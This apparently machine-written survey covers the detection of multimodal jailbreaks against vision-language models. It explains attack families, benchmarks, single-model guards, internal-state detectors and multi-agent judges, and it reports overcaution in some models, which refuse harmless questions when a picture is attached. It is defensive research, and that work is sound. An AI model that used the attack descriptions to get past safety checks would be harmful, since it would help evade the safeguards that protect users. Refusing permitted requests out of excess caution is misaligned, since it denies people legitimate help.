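# Detecting multimodal jailbreaks with several reasoning agents

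## What a multimodal jailbreak is and how detection is measured

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text as input and answers in text. Its developers train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input designed to make the model produce what its safety rules forbid, and a multimodal jailbreak uses an image together with text to do so. Companies that run VLMs can add detectors that look for the attack in the input, harm in the answer, or both. The detector is often a guard model, a separate model that labels a request or an answer as safe or unsafe. Some researchers have instead built detectors from several model-driven agents, which examine the same material, criticise each other's interpretations and revise them before reaching a verdict.

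### How an image and a text become one input

Most VLMs have three parts, which *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making such models cheaper to run, sets out in order. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors. A projector, usually a small network, maps these onto visual tokens, which are vectors of the same kind as those that stand for pieces of words. The system then joins the visual tokens to the text tokens of the request and passes the whole sequence to a language model, which writes the answer one token at a time. With V for the visual tokens, T for the text tokens and y₁ … y_L for the tokens of the answer Y, the probability of an answer is

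p(Y | V, T) = ∏ⱼ p(yⱼ | V, T, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁).

According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most of the larger Gemma 4 models split an image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, run them through an encoder with 550 million parameters and pass at most 1,120 visual tokens to the language model. The 12-billion-parameter version has no encoder and uses a single matrix multiplication to turn patches of 48 by 48 pixels into input for the language model. Both designs output text. The *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026) explains that training leaves visual tokens out of the loss, so the model never learns to generate them. The language model therefore has to write any refusal, and an image can prompt one only through the vectors it contributes.

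Safety training done mostly on text can fail there. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, collected 20,531 harmful images, generated a caption for each, and gave models either the image or the caption. Qwen-VL-Chat avoided giving a toxic answer for 87% of the captions about guns and 6% of the gun images, and LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B did so for 52% and 2%. Xu and colleagues traced the difference to particular layers of the language model, where refusals begin and where the internal vectors of an image differ from those of a caption with the same meaning. Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, attribute this kind of mismatch to the data themselves and expect it to persist in larger models.

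Newer models refuse far more than the weak models of 2024, but they still refuse harmful text more reliably than harmful scenes. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, gave ten VLMs a neutral request to list the steps of the activity in a picture. Depending on the model, refusal rates ranged from 10% to 93% when the picture showed a harmful scene and from 62% to 100% when it showed harmful text. Li and colleagues had chosen intents that models mostly refuse as plain text, so these rates are weak evidence about borderline requests.

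Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the model during a multimodal jailbreak. One explanation is that the image disrupts the model's ability to tell harmful input from harmless input. In *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the model recognizes the harm but still fails to refuse. In their experiments, a linear classifier could separate harmless, refused and jailbroken inputs using the model's internal vectors, and many of the harmful answers contained safety warnings. Their main evidence comes from prompts with openly harmful text, so it is unclear whether the same holds when the danger comes from the combination of text and image.

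Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, studied that case. They built 60 pairs of images that differ only in one small region, such as a traffic light that turns red, and asked three models whether a request was safe given the image. The models judged an unsafe image safe in 78 cases, but in 61 of those they correctly answered a direct question about the detail that made it unsafe. So the model often already has the information a detector needs, and a different question can bring it out.

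### Families of attack

Attackers can put the harmful request in the image, as lettering or a flowchart, and enter only an innocuous instruction as text. They can alter pixels, sometimes too subtly for a person to notice, so that the encoder's output pushes the model towards compliance. They can also split the harmful meaning between an image and a text that are each harmless alone. Ren, Dras and Naseem (2025) list all three methods in *Agentic Moderation* and add that attackers also combine them.

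Implicit risk is harm that shows only when image, text and context are read together. *ShieldVLM* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to find the courage to overcome an obstacle, which the accompanying picture shows to be a police cordon. A model that would warn the user if the whole question were written out may give advice when the cordon appears only in the picture.

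A survey by Liu, Cui and colleagues (2024), *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses against Multimodal Generative Models*, describes the attack as an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses an input x that maximises the expected harmfulness of the model's answer, S_harm(M(x)), while keeping the visible toxicity of the input, S_tox(x), below a threshold ε. A filter that scores how toxic an input looks is therefore a poor defence on its own, because the attacker has already optimised the input to score low.

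### Three tasks, and where a check can sit

Papers on "multimodal safety detection" often mix three tasks. Detecting a jailbreak attempt means labelling the input, regardless of how the model responds. Judging an answer means deciding whether the model's output is harmful, given what the user asked. Moderating posts means labelling memes and other image-text messages that people publish for each other. Cui and colleagues distinguish these as prompts, dialogues and statements.

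The same item can get opposite labels depending on the task. An attack that the model refuses is a positive case for input detection but a negative one for judging answers. A hateful meme breaks a platform's rules but is not a jailbreak attempt, and asking a VLM to explain why it is offensive is a legitimate request. A good score on detecting hateful memes is therefore weak evidence that a system can detect attacks. The agent systems in this field are also not all designed for the same task.

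*SelfGuard* (2026) addresses the input task. Its detector learns from harmless image-text pairs and from versions of those pairs whose meaning or format the researchers have altered, so it does not need a collection of known attacks. The evaluation covers fixed attacks and shifts in the data, but leaves to future work the harder case in which an attacker adjusts image and text together to evade the detector. Any detector's published score may omit this case.

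A check can run before the model, after it, or in a loop around it. A check before the model can stop an attack before any answer exists, but it has to predict what the answer would have been. Some of these methods work on the encoder's output. CIDER, described in a survey by Liu and colleagues, removes noise from the image step by step and flags the input if the similarity between image and text changes too much. A check after the model can examine the answer itself, but the model has to generate it first. JailGuard, also in the survey, makes several altered copies of an input and compares the model's answers to them, since alterations tend to disrupt attacks more than ordinary questions.

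In a loop, the system screens the request, drafts an answer, checks the draft and sends it back with corrections if something is wrong. This can produce a useful reply where a plain filter could only block, but each pass adds model calls.

### Why use several agents

An agent is a model call, or a series of calls, with its own role, instructions and sometimes tools or memory. Agents are homogeneous if they all run on one underlying model and heterogeneous if they run on different models. In a debate, agents read and answer each other's arguments before a decision. Every debating agent speaks once per round. The arbiter is the agent that reads the debate and gives the verdict. Reflection, which can be used without debate, is a step in which an agent criticises an earlier output so that it or another agent can revise it.

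The usual argument for using several agents begins with the variety of things a moderator has to notice. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), which introduced a test set for implicit risk, names three abilities that such cases require: integrating image and text, knowing the relevant laws and customs, and reasoning about what the user might do. A single model call has to do all of this at once, while separate agents can divide the work, with one describing the picture, another looking for an innocent reading, and a third considering consequences. In an example from Cui and colleagues, chrysanthemums at a wedding seem harmless unless someone points out that some cultures associate them with mourning.

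Agents can also correct a first judgment. Ren and colleagues complain that most moderators return only "safe" or "unsafe" and cannot reason about attacks whose intent is implicit. An objection from another agent forces a second look at a specific detail. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues provide some evidence that this could work, since their models usually identified the hazard when asked directly, but they did not test agents. Agents built on the same model share their training, so they probably miss many of the same things, and a persuasive but mistaken objection can overturn a correct verdict.

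### Precision, recall and the attack success rate

Suppose a detector examines 100 items, of which 40 are harmful. It catches 34 of the harmful ones and raises 7 false alarms.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34 true positives (TP) | 7 false positives (FP) |
| Passed | 6 false negatives (FN) | 53 true negatives (TN) |

The standard measures follow from these four counts:

- Precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful: TP / (TP + FP) = 34/41 = 0.83
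- Recall, the share of harmful items that the detector flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 34/40 = 0.85
- F1, the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.84
- False positive rate, the share of harmless items that the detector wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN) = 7/60 = 0.12

Precision depends on how common harmful items are, so a figure from a test set where they make up 40% will not carry over to a service where attacks are rare.

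Work on jailbreaks more often reports the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempted attacks that obtain a harmful answer. ASR measures the detector and the model together. If the 40 harmful items above are all attacks, 6 get past the detector. If the model then refuses 2 of those and answers the other 4 harmfully, the ASR is 4/40, or 10%.

A low ASR is easy to reach. A detector that flags all 100 items brings it to zero with perfect recall, but precision drops to 0.40 and the false positive rate rises to 1, which makes the service unusable. A model can also have a low ASR because it fails to give sensible answers. Ren and colleagues sort every response to an attack into harmful completion, refusal or "non-following", which means irrelevant or nonsensical output. Llama 3.2 Vision, with no added protection, had an ASR of only 6%, but it refused just 21% of the attacks. The remaining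 73% of responses were non-following, so the low ASR is not good evidence of effective safety training.

This kind of overcaution occurs in practice. Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the ten models that Li and colleagues tested, refused 6% of harmless questions sent without a picture and 42% of them when sent with a harmful picture. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026) found that models given safety instructions often decline questions about an image that they answer correctly without those instructions. An ASR should therefore be reported with a measure of how the model handles harmless requests or how useful its answers are. *Can't See the Forest for the Trees* (2025) includes a separate set of cases that test for oversensitivity, and *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* scores each answer for effectiveness as well as safety.

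Researchers also need a way to decide whether an attack succeeded. They use human raters, trained classifiers, lists of refusal phrases such as "I cannot", or a large model as judge. *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* found that GPT-4V's safety judgments matched those of people 82% of the time. At that level of agreement, a difference of two or three points between systems deserves little weight.

### The test sets that recur

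*MM-SafetyBench* (2023) has 5,040 image-question pairs in 13 scenarios. It pairs each of 1,680 questions with three images, which *SGM* (2025) describes as a generated picture, an image of text, and a combination of both. FigStep, as Liu and colleagues describe it, consists of 500 harmful questions on ten topics, reworded as instructions and turned into images of text. SIUO, the test set from *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output*, has 269 cases in nine domains where a harmless image and a harmless text are unsafe together. Hateful Memes, which Facebook AI released in 2020, contains more than 10,000 memes, and many of the hateful ones have a harmless near-copy with a different image or caption.

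Those near-copies, which *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (2020) calls benign confounders, are included to defeat detectors that use only the words or only the picture. In an example from *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?* (2025), "Love the way you smell today" is a compliment on its own but an insult over a photograph of a skunk. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), the evaluation data are half hateful and half harmless, and confounders make up 40% of the total. With that many harmless examples, researchers can measure a proper false positive rate, but for detecting hateful posts rather than jailbreak attacks.

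MM-SafetyBench, FigStep and SIUO are collections of risky inputs, so they can yield an ASR or a recall but not a false positive rate. To measure that, researchers have to add harmless items themselves, and their choice of items can make the rate low or high. SIUO is the hardest of the three for a surface filter. The safety filter on Azure's GPT-4V service rated about 95% of its entries safe. MM-SafetyBench's scenarios include legal opinion, financial advice and political lobbying alongside violence and fraud. Ren and colleagues left out the professional-advice and lobbying cases because modern models generally handle them safely without refusing, so two papers that report an ASR on MM-SafetyBench may have tested different scenarios.

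## Guards built from a single model

The simplest guard models return only a label, while others write out their reasoning first. Other methods skip the written verdict and compute a score from a VLM's internal vectors or output probabilities. All of these usually need less compute than several agents discussing an input, so a multi-agent system has to outperform them to justify its extra model calls.

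### Classifiers that output a label

Llama Guard 3 Vision, from 2024, is an 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model that Meta fine-tuned (trained further on a narrower set of examples) to classify content. It takes a user's text and image, with or without a model's answer, and labels them safe or unsafe. Its successor, the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, performs the tasks of both Llama Guard 3 Vision and the text-only Llama Guard 3. According to *GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Meta made Llama Guard 4 by pruning a larger general model, Llama 4 Scout, and fine-tuning what remained.

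Scores for Llama Guard 3 Vision and Llama Guard 4 depend heavily on the input. *OMNIGUARD* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama Guard 3 Vision on three sets of images without any conversation, and the model labelled every image safe. Its F1 was therefore 0 on all three sets, although its accuracy ranged from 56% to 75% because many of the images were harmless. Meta designed the model for conversations about images, so this result mostly reflects its narrow design. In tests by Zhu, Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 4 did little better on images alone, with F1 scores of 4 and 18 out of 100 on two sets. It scored 49 on SPA-VL, which pairs questions with images.

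Llama Guard 4 looks much stronger as a filter against known jailbreaks. In *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition*, Yeon, Ha and colleagues (2026) put it in front of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an older VLM with weak defences, and attacked the combination with questions from MM-SafetyBench. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 84% to 4% for requests written as text in an image. It fell from 95% to 20% for an attack that encodes the forbidden words in colours, so that recovering them takes both image and text. On VLSU, a test set that includes harm split between image and text, 17% to 28% of the visual and cross-modal attacks still succeeded.

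Cui and colleagues had seen a similar weakness in a pilot test of moderation services and guard models, which detected explicit harm far more accurately than implicit risk. A classifier of this kind labels images and text directly, without writing out any reasoning first. That may be enough for openly harmful input, but implicit risk has to be inferred.

### Guards that reason before they decide

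Cui and colleagues built ShieldVLM to make that inference explicit. The model receives safety guidelines and an image-text pair, writes an analysis of how the pair might break the guidelines, and then labels the pair. They also built MMIT, a dataset of 2,100 posts and prompts with implicit risk. GPT-4o listed harmful scenarios and split each into a text and an image description, which an image generator turned into a picture. GPT-4o then checked that each half was safe on its own and that the two together still conveyed the harm, and people reviewed the results.

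MMIT sorts its items by how the harm arises. For example, a picture can change the meaning of a word, or it can make an ordinary act offensive, such as telling a joke when the picture shows people in mourning. The dataset contains only harmful items, so it cannot be used to measure a false positive rate. In the last round of checking, GPT-4o was asked to explain why each item was harmful, and annotators revised any item it described as safe. The set therefore leans towards items whose harm GPT-4o can explain when given a hint. Cui and colleagues report that ShieldVLM outperformed existing services and guard models on both implicit and explicit harm.

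*GuardReasoner-VL* (Liu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a guard is trained. The training data began as 123,096 labelled samples, of which 63,799 were text, 13,267 were images and 46,030 were image-text pairs. GPT-4o wrote the reasoning for each sample, averaging about five short steps per sample and 631,795 steps in total. GPT-4o received the correct labels, with instructions to reason towards them without mentioning them. The guard therefore learned from justifications of known verdicts, so a fluent explanation from it is weak evidence of how it reached its verdict.

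The first training stage is supervised. Liu and colleagues took two open VLMs from Alibaba, Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and trained them to reproduce the reasoning and the labels by minimising

L = −E[log P(R, Y | Q, X, S)].

Here Q is the instruction, X the user's request, S the protected model's answer, R the reasoning, and Y a pair of labels, one for the request and one for the answer.

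They then ran the model four times on each training sample and kept only the samples it got wrong every time. They also merged random pairs of these hard samples by joining the texts and combining the images, and labelled the result harmful if either original was harmful. The merged samples made up a fifth of the roughly 12,000 samples used in the next stage, and trained the guard to find a harmful part inside mostly harmless material.

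The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts and a formula scores them. For each sample the guard writes 16 attempts with rewards r₁ … r₁₆. Training makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

so only attempts that beat the average of their group gain probability. A limit on how far one update can shift the probabilities starts at about 20% and shrinks towards zero, which allows large changes early and small ones late. The reward itself is

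r = (r_safety − 1) / min(l, β)².

The term r_safety is 1 if both labels are right, 0.5 if one is, and 0 if neither is or if the output has the wrong format. The length of the reasoning, l, runs from 0 to 1, and β caps the length that counts toward the score. A fully correct attempt scores 0 at any length. An attempt with both labels wrong scores −16 at a length of 0.25 but only −4 at 0.5, so longer reasoning reduces the penalty on hard samples. For a shorter-reasoning "Eco" version, Liu and colleagues set β to 1/6, which removes any benefit from reasoning beyond that length. The 7B Eco model wrote 180 tokens per item, against 208 for the standard one, and its F1 was about one point lower.

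The table gives F1 scores for labelling requests, by type of input. The text column averages results from six test sets, while the other two columns each use one.

| Guard | Text | Image only | Image and text | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation API | 35.3 | 44.4 | 63.0 | 44.2 |
| Azure Content Safety API | 54.3 | 26.4 | 43.6 | 45.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, 11B | 67.2 | 0.5 | 54.9 | 48.0 |
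| Qwen2.5-VL-Instruct, 7B, no guard training | 58.0 | 43.9 | 66.0 | 56.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL, 7B | 79.9 | 70.8 | 85.6 | 79.1 |

At judging answers about images, GuardReasoner-VL scored 73.2 and Llama Guard 3 Vision 41.4. These gaps are large, but the test data favour the new model. The image test is a held-out fifth of the pool that supplied the model's training images, and the image-text test comes from SPA-VL, which also supplied its training pairs. HoliSafe, a set of image-text pairs that is not among the model's training sources, is a fairer test. On HoliSafe, Zhu, Liu and colleagues measured an F1 of 74.4 for GuardReasoner-VL and 36.5 for Llama Guard 4. GuardReasoner-VL keeps its advantage over the classifier on new material, although its score is about 11 points below the one in the table.

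Liu and colleagues also tested which parts of their training method matter. Supervised training with the reasoning steps worked better than training on labels alone. Text, images and text-image pairs each contributed, but a model trained only on images became worse at judging text. In the reinforcement stage, F1 fell when they removed the merged samples, the shrinking limit or the length term.

The results for OmniGuard show more clearly how much of the gain comes from reasoning. The model outputs a label, the categories of harm and a written critique. Zhu, Wen and colleagues trained it on more than 210,000 samples of text, images, video and audio, with critiques that larger models wrote after seeing the correct label. They compared the 7B version with the same base model trained on labels alone. On images, the base model had an F1 score of 56.3, which rose to 74.0 with training on labels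 and to 75.2 with critiques added. On text, the scores were 66.6, 75.7 and 77.2. Labelled examples therefore produced nearly all the improvement on inputs of a single type, and critiques added one or two points.

The critiques seem to help more when the model has to combine two kinds of input. Training on labels alone made the model less accurate than the untrained base on a test that pairs video with text and on one that pairs audio with text, while training with critiques improved accuracy on both and on MM-SafetyBench. This fits the idea that implicit risk calls for reasoning. However, Zhu, Wen and colleagues report only accuracy for these tests, as they do for collections that contain only unsafe items. On such a collection, a guard can also improve its accuracy by flagging more of everything.

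GuardReasoner-Omni, the 2026 successor to GuardReasoner-VL, adds video and audio and uses 181,000 training samples. A large model wrote the reasoning steps for its training data. In an extra check, a judge model looked for gaps and unfaithful claims in these steps, and the first model then corrected them. Zhu, Liu and colleagues also changed how they chose samples for reinforcement learning, keeping only those on which eight attempts gave a mixture of right and wrong answers. They probably did this because, under the advantage formula, attempts that all earn the same reward have an advantage of zero, so the model learns nothing from them.

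The new reward pushes the other way on length. It starts from the share of the two labels that are right, and subtracts a penalty only if both are:

penalty = 0.4 × tanh(max(0, L − 250) / 250),

where L is the number of tokens. A correct answer of 500 tokens loses about 0.3 and scores 0.7. Because the penalty never reaches 0.4, a long answer with both labels right always beats a short one with only one right. In the 7B model, this stage cut the average output from 280 tokens to 177 and raised F1 by about a point for both requests and answers.

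On requests with images, GuardReasoner-Omni averaged 92.4, against 76.1 for GuardReasoner-VL and 38.8 for Llama Guard 4. The gains over GuardReasoner-VL were uneven. The score rose from 77 to nearly 100 on SPA-VL, which was part of the training data, but fell slightly on VLGuard, which was also a source of training data. The most convincing gain is on HoliSafe, where F1 rose from 74 to 93, because Zhu, Liu and colleagues did not train on it. Judging answers remains harder than judging requests, with an F1 of 71 for answers to SPA-VL's questions.

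### Checking the reasoning as well as the answer

Some VLMs write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can contain harmful material even when the answer is harmless. *GuardTrace-VL* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that works out how to get past the lock on an electrical distribution box and then advises the user to call a professional. A guard that reads only the question and the answer would probably pass this response. A guard that reads the reasoning but not the image may not recognise the box as restricted equipment. GuardTrace-VL reads the image, question, reasoning and answer together.

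To get training data, Xiang and colleagues turned text questions from a safety test set into image-text inputs, some of them with known jailbreak methods, and collected full outputs from three open reasoning models. Three other VLMs then each wrote an analysis of every item and labelled it safe, potentially harmful or harmful. The votes determined how the item entered training:

- All three agreed on 4,625 items, which served for ordinary supervised training.
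- Two agreed on 4,950 items. The guard learned to prefer the majority's analysis to the minority's.
- All three differed on 287 items, and human experts chose a correct and an incorrect analysis for each.

The second stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an input x with a preferred output y⁺ and a rejected output y⁻, it minimises

L = −log σ(β [log(p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x)) − log(p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x))]),

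where p is the model in training, p_ref is a frozen copy from the previous stage, σ is the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how sharply preferences count. The loss falls as the model, compared with its earlier self, shifts probability from the rejected analysis to the preferred one.

In the iterative step, Xiang and colleagues ran the resulting model on its own second-stage data and looked for items where it contradicted the label. A stronger model, Qwen3-VL-Plus, determined whether the guard or the label was wrong. If the guard was wrong, its output became the new rejected example. The 726 examples produced this way were combined with the experts' 287 for a second round of DPO. Although the process is called iterative, it makes only one pass over the model's own errors.

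On the authors' 2,000-item test, the 3B model averaged an F1 of 93.10. GPT-5 scored 88.86 with the same instructions, Llama Guard 4 scored 79.55 and GuardReasoner-VL 74.32. The base model scored 47.7. Weighting the stage results by subset size gives an average of 90.7 after supervised training, 92.1 after the first round of DPO and 93.1 after the second, so most of the improvement came from supervised training on the unanimous votes.

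The test design somewhat favored GuardTrace-VL. About 14% of the test items are "potentially harmful", and Xiang and colleagues counted these as harmful for every model. GuardTrace-VL had learned this middle category, while guards with a fixed safe-or-unsafe output had not. GPT-5 could use all three labels, so GuardTrace-VL's four-point lead over it is more informative than its lead over Llama Guard 4. GuardTrace-VL also led GPT-5 on the half of the test built from sources outside GuardTrace-VL's training data.

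Among the older guards, Llama Guard 4, which only outputs labels, here beat GuardReasoner-VL, which reasons. Neither model was trained for transcripts of another model's reasoning, so the result does not show which is better in general, but a guard's ranking does depend on the format of its input.

Xiang and colleagues also tested text-only guards on written captions in place of the images. On a subset of jailbreak images, the best of these guards scored 88.9, compared with 92.4 for GuardTrace-VL. A good caption therefore keeps most, but not all, of the evidence. The same loss could affect any multi-agent system in which one agent describes the picture and the others read only the description.

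### Detectors that use internal states or output probabilities

A VLM's internal vectors carry information about harm before the model writes a word. Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026), in *SALLIE*, use this to detect jailbreaks and prompt injections, which are instructions planted in content to override those of the application. They first ran about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious inputs through a small open VLM. At every layer they stored the vector at the last position of the input, which can draw on all the image and text tokens before it. SALLIE then handles a new input x in four steps:

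1. The VLM reads the input once and generates nothing.
2. At each layer l in a chosen range, the detector finds the k stored vectors closest in direction to the new one. It computes the share that came from malicious inputs, pₗ(x) = (1/k) Σ yᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a malicious neighbour and 0 for a harmless one.
3. It averages these shares over the chosen layers to get p̄(x).
4. It flags the input if p̄(x) is at least a threshold τ.

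Each VLM needs its own threshold. For images, SALLIE checks 11 neighbours at each of 8 layers in Phi-3.5-vision, 88 in all, and with a τ of 0.06 it raises an alarm if at least 6 are malicious. In Gemma 3, it checks 11 neighbours at each of 17 layers, and with a τ of 0.95 at least 178 of the 187 must be malicious. Azov and colleagues chose both thresholds to miss the fewest attacks while raising at most one false alarm per 1,000 harmless validation inputs.

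That limit did not hold on the test data. With Phi-3.5, SALLIE caught all 646 visual attacks but wrongly flagged 11% of the harmless visual inputs. With Gemma 3, it raised no false alarms on images but missed 29% of the attacks, including all 140 from one source. An alternative Phi-3.5 configuration used the same layers and number of neighbours as Gemma 3, with only the threshold adjusted. It reached an F1 of 99 on images with no false alarms. The signal can evidently separate attacks from harmless images, but an operator needs representative data to set the threshold.

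The visual jailbreaks in this test all come from FigStep, so they are images of written instructions, and the harmless images come from ordinary question-answering sets. The result is therefore weak evidence about implicit risk. On text and images together, SALLIE with Phi-3.5 had an F1 of 87, while GPT-4.1 mini, which was only asked to judge each input, had 93.

SALLIE needs access to the model's internal vectors, so only someone who hosts an open-weight model can use it directly. A company that uses a closed model through an API could run a small open VLM in front of it as a detector, but Azov and colleagues did not test this. SALLIE saves time because it generates no text. Checking a 1,000-token text takes 0.2 to 0.7 seconds, depending on the VLM. Checking an image takes 0.5 to 2 seconds, excluding the vision encoder and some data transfer. JailGuard, which relies on altered copies of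 the input, generated eight answers per check and took about 13 seconds in Azov and colleagues' reproduction.

FlowGuard, the detector by Yeon and colleagues, needs less access. It queries the protected VLM with the text alone, with the image and a neutral request such as "Describe this image", and with both, and each time records the probabilities of the first output token. Writing these distributions as P_text, P_image and P_both, it computes four numbers:

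- U_v = D_KL(P_both ‖ P_text), how far the image moves the prediction away from the one based on text alone
- U_t = D_KL(P_both ‖ P_image), how far the text moves it away from the one based on the image alone
- R = 1 − JSD(P_text ‖ P_image), how well the two separate predictions agree
- S = ½[H(P_text) + H(P_image)] − H(P_both), how much uncertainty falls when the model has both

D_KL and JSD measure the difference between two distributions, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty. With harmless inputs, image and text usually help each other and S is positive. In one stress test, S was +0.42 for harmless inputs and −0.31 under attack. An anomaly detector learns the normal range of the four numbers from 10,000 harmless image-question pairs and flags anything outside it.

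On LLaVA-1.5-7B, FlowGuard kept the ASR at or below 14.2% for every attack, and below 10% for attacks combining image and text. Llama Guard 4 was better against text-only attacks. FlowGuard wrongly flagged 2.4% of harmless inputs and took 1.3 seconds per input, compared with 2.3 seconds for Llama Guard 4. It also worked on GPT-4.1 mini, where the API returns only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, with an average ASR of 10.4%. It cannot be used with services that return only text, without token probabilities.

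Yeon and colleagues also tested the detector against an attacker who knows it and optimises against it. They measured detection with AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a random attack as more suspicious than a random harmless input. AUROC fell from 0.94 overall to as low as 0.78 before the attack stopped working, but the attacker never managed to look normal and succeed often at the same time.

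*SelfGuard* requires no access to the protected model and takes its features from CLIP, which has separate encoders for images and text. It adds up three scores: how badly the image and text mismatch, how far the input's resemblance to a stored list of harmful concepts departs from the usual, and how much the input's format looks like a disguise. On MM-SafetyBench, the mismatch score alone gave an AUROC of 0.87, and all three scores together gave 0.98. The harmless inputs in that test were ordinary. When the researchers rewrote harmless questions to be long, complex or written to a template, SelfGuard flagged 20% of them while catching 99% of the attacks. The five other detectors in the same test flagged between 27% and 40% of the rewritten questions.

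SALLIE and FlowGuard both leave conversations of several turns to future work. LLaVAShield, another guard built from a single model, is designed for them.

### What a multi-agent system should be compared with

In 2025, one 7B model beat Llama Guard 3 Vision by 20 or 30 points. If a multi-agent system does the same, the improvement could come from the discussion between agents, but it could equally come from written reasoning, training on images or a stronger underlying model. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-VL-7B outscored Llama Guard 3 Vision by more than eight points without any guard training. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, GPT-5 outscored Llama Guard 4 by nine. Agents that run on a strong general model therefore start with a lead that doesn't come from their discussion.

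Instructions also affect how accurately a single model labels samples. Xiang and colleagues checked their labelling method against experts on 150 samples. One VLM reached an F1 of 83 when instructed to write a structured analysis before its label. Without the analysis, its F1 was 70, and precision dropped from 88% to 61%. The sample is small, but the difference is bigger than many that researchers report between whole systems, and it required no second agent.

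The most informative baseline is therefore the agents' own underlying model, called once with the same safety rules and told to reason before it decides. The comparison should also include a trained reasoning guard, tested on data that neither it nor the agents have seen, and a recent classifier, since Llama Guard 4 beat GuardReasoner-VL on at least one test. The advantage of Aetheria, in which a strict and a lenient agent debate, depends on which baselines its developers chose.

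GuardTrace-VL also complicates the case for debate. Its training labels came largely from three models that examined each item separately and voted, and a single 3B model then learned to reproduce their judgment. A guard can evidently gain some of the benefit of several opinions through training, which the operator does only once. Debate on every request has to add something more, such as catching a kind of attack that the training data did not contain or applying a new rule without retraining. For new rules, a single model given the rule in its instructions is still an alternative to debate.

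## Text-only systems in which several agents judge a jailbreak

Researchers divided safety judgments among several agents for text before they did so for images. AutoDefense, from 2024, splits the reasoning behind a verdict into steps and gives each step to a different agent. The Multi-Agent Judge, from November 2025, has two agents argue opposite sides before a third decides. Both systems examine a model's finished answer. Experiments on both also test a single agent running on the same model as the group, which gives some idea of whether the extra agents help.

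### How AutoDefense divides the work

Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *AutoDefense*, wanted small open models to protect larger ones. Their system waits for the protected model's answer and never reads the user's prompt, because wording that tricked the protected model could also trick the agents. An input agent places the answer in a template that contains OpenAI's usage policies. Three agents then work on it in turn:

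1. The intention analyser describes what the answer is for, including any implied meaning.
2. The prompt analyser guesses three requests that could have produced the answer.
3. The judge reads both analyses and labels the answer valid or invalid.

An output agent either releases the answer or replaces it with a fixed refusal.

Reconstructing the request is the most original step. A jailbreak prompt often combines a harmful request with instructions that discourage refusal. The answer reflects the request much more than those instructions, so an agent can often recover the plain request from the answer. Zeng and colleagues expected the plain request to trigger the safety training of the agents' own model.

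A coordinator calls the agents in a fixed order. Each agent receives the earlier messages, but none answers objections or revises its work, so the agents divide the task rather than debate it.

In one published run, agents based on Llama 2 judged an answer that gave a general overview of how people forge identification. The intention analyser found that the text would help someone commit fraud, the prompt analyser proposed requests for a fake ID, and the judge rejected the answer. In a two-agent run on the same text, the analyser refused to analyse it, but the judge still rejected it. Some of the protection therefore seems to come from the underlying model's safety training rather than from the agents' roles.

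Vicuna-13B, a model with less safety training, did worse. It reviewed jokes for a roast of a Muslim man who uses a wheelchair. Its intention analyser called the jokes light-hearted, its prompt analyser reconstructed requests for jokes that would offend nobody, and its judge approved the jokes. When agents work in a fixed sequence, an early mistake can affect every later step.

### One, two or three agents

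The main experiment used GPT-3.5 as the protected model. Zeng and colleagues asked it 390 harmful questions five times each, using an attack that discouraged refusals. A keyword filter picked out clear refusals, and GPT-4 graded the remaining answers. Zeng and colleagues measured the false positive rate on 1,000 ordinary instructions and answers from the Alpaca dataset.

The single agent analysed the intention, reconstructed the request and judged the answer in one call. The two-agent version had one analyser and one judge. When the agents ran on Llama 2 13B, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 55.7% with no defence to 9.4% with one agent and 8.0% with three. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) define the defence success rate in *SoK* as the relative reduction in ASR, (α − α_d)/α, where α is the ASR without the defence and α_d the ASR with it. The defence success rate was therefore 83% with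 one agent and 86% with three.

The single agent therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The ASR was 21.3% with Llama Guard, which was given both prompt and answer, and 43.6% with Self Defense, an older method that also asks a model whether an answer is harmful. Zeng and colleagues attribute their single agent's advantage over Self Defense to the agent's step-by-step analysis.

Results with other models behind the agents were less consistent. All figures are percentages, and FPR stands for false positive rate.

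| Model behind the agents | ASR, 1 agent | ASR, 2 agents | ASR, 3 agents | FPR, 1 agent | FPR, 2 agents | FPR, 3 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 7.4 | 12.9 | 14.0 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 10.9 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 17.2 | 40.3 | 37.3 |
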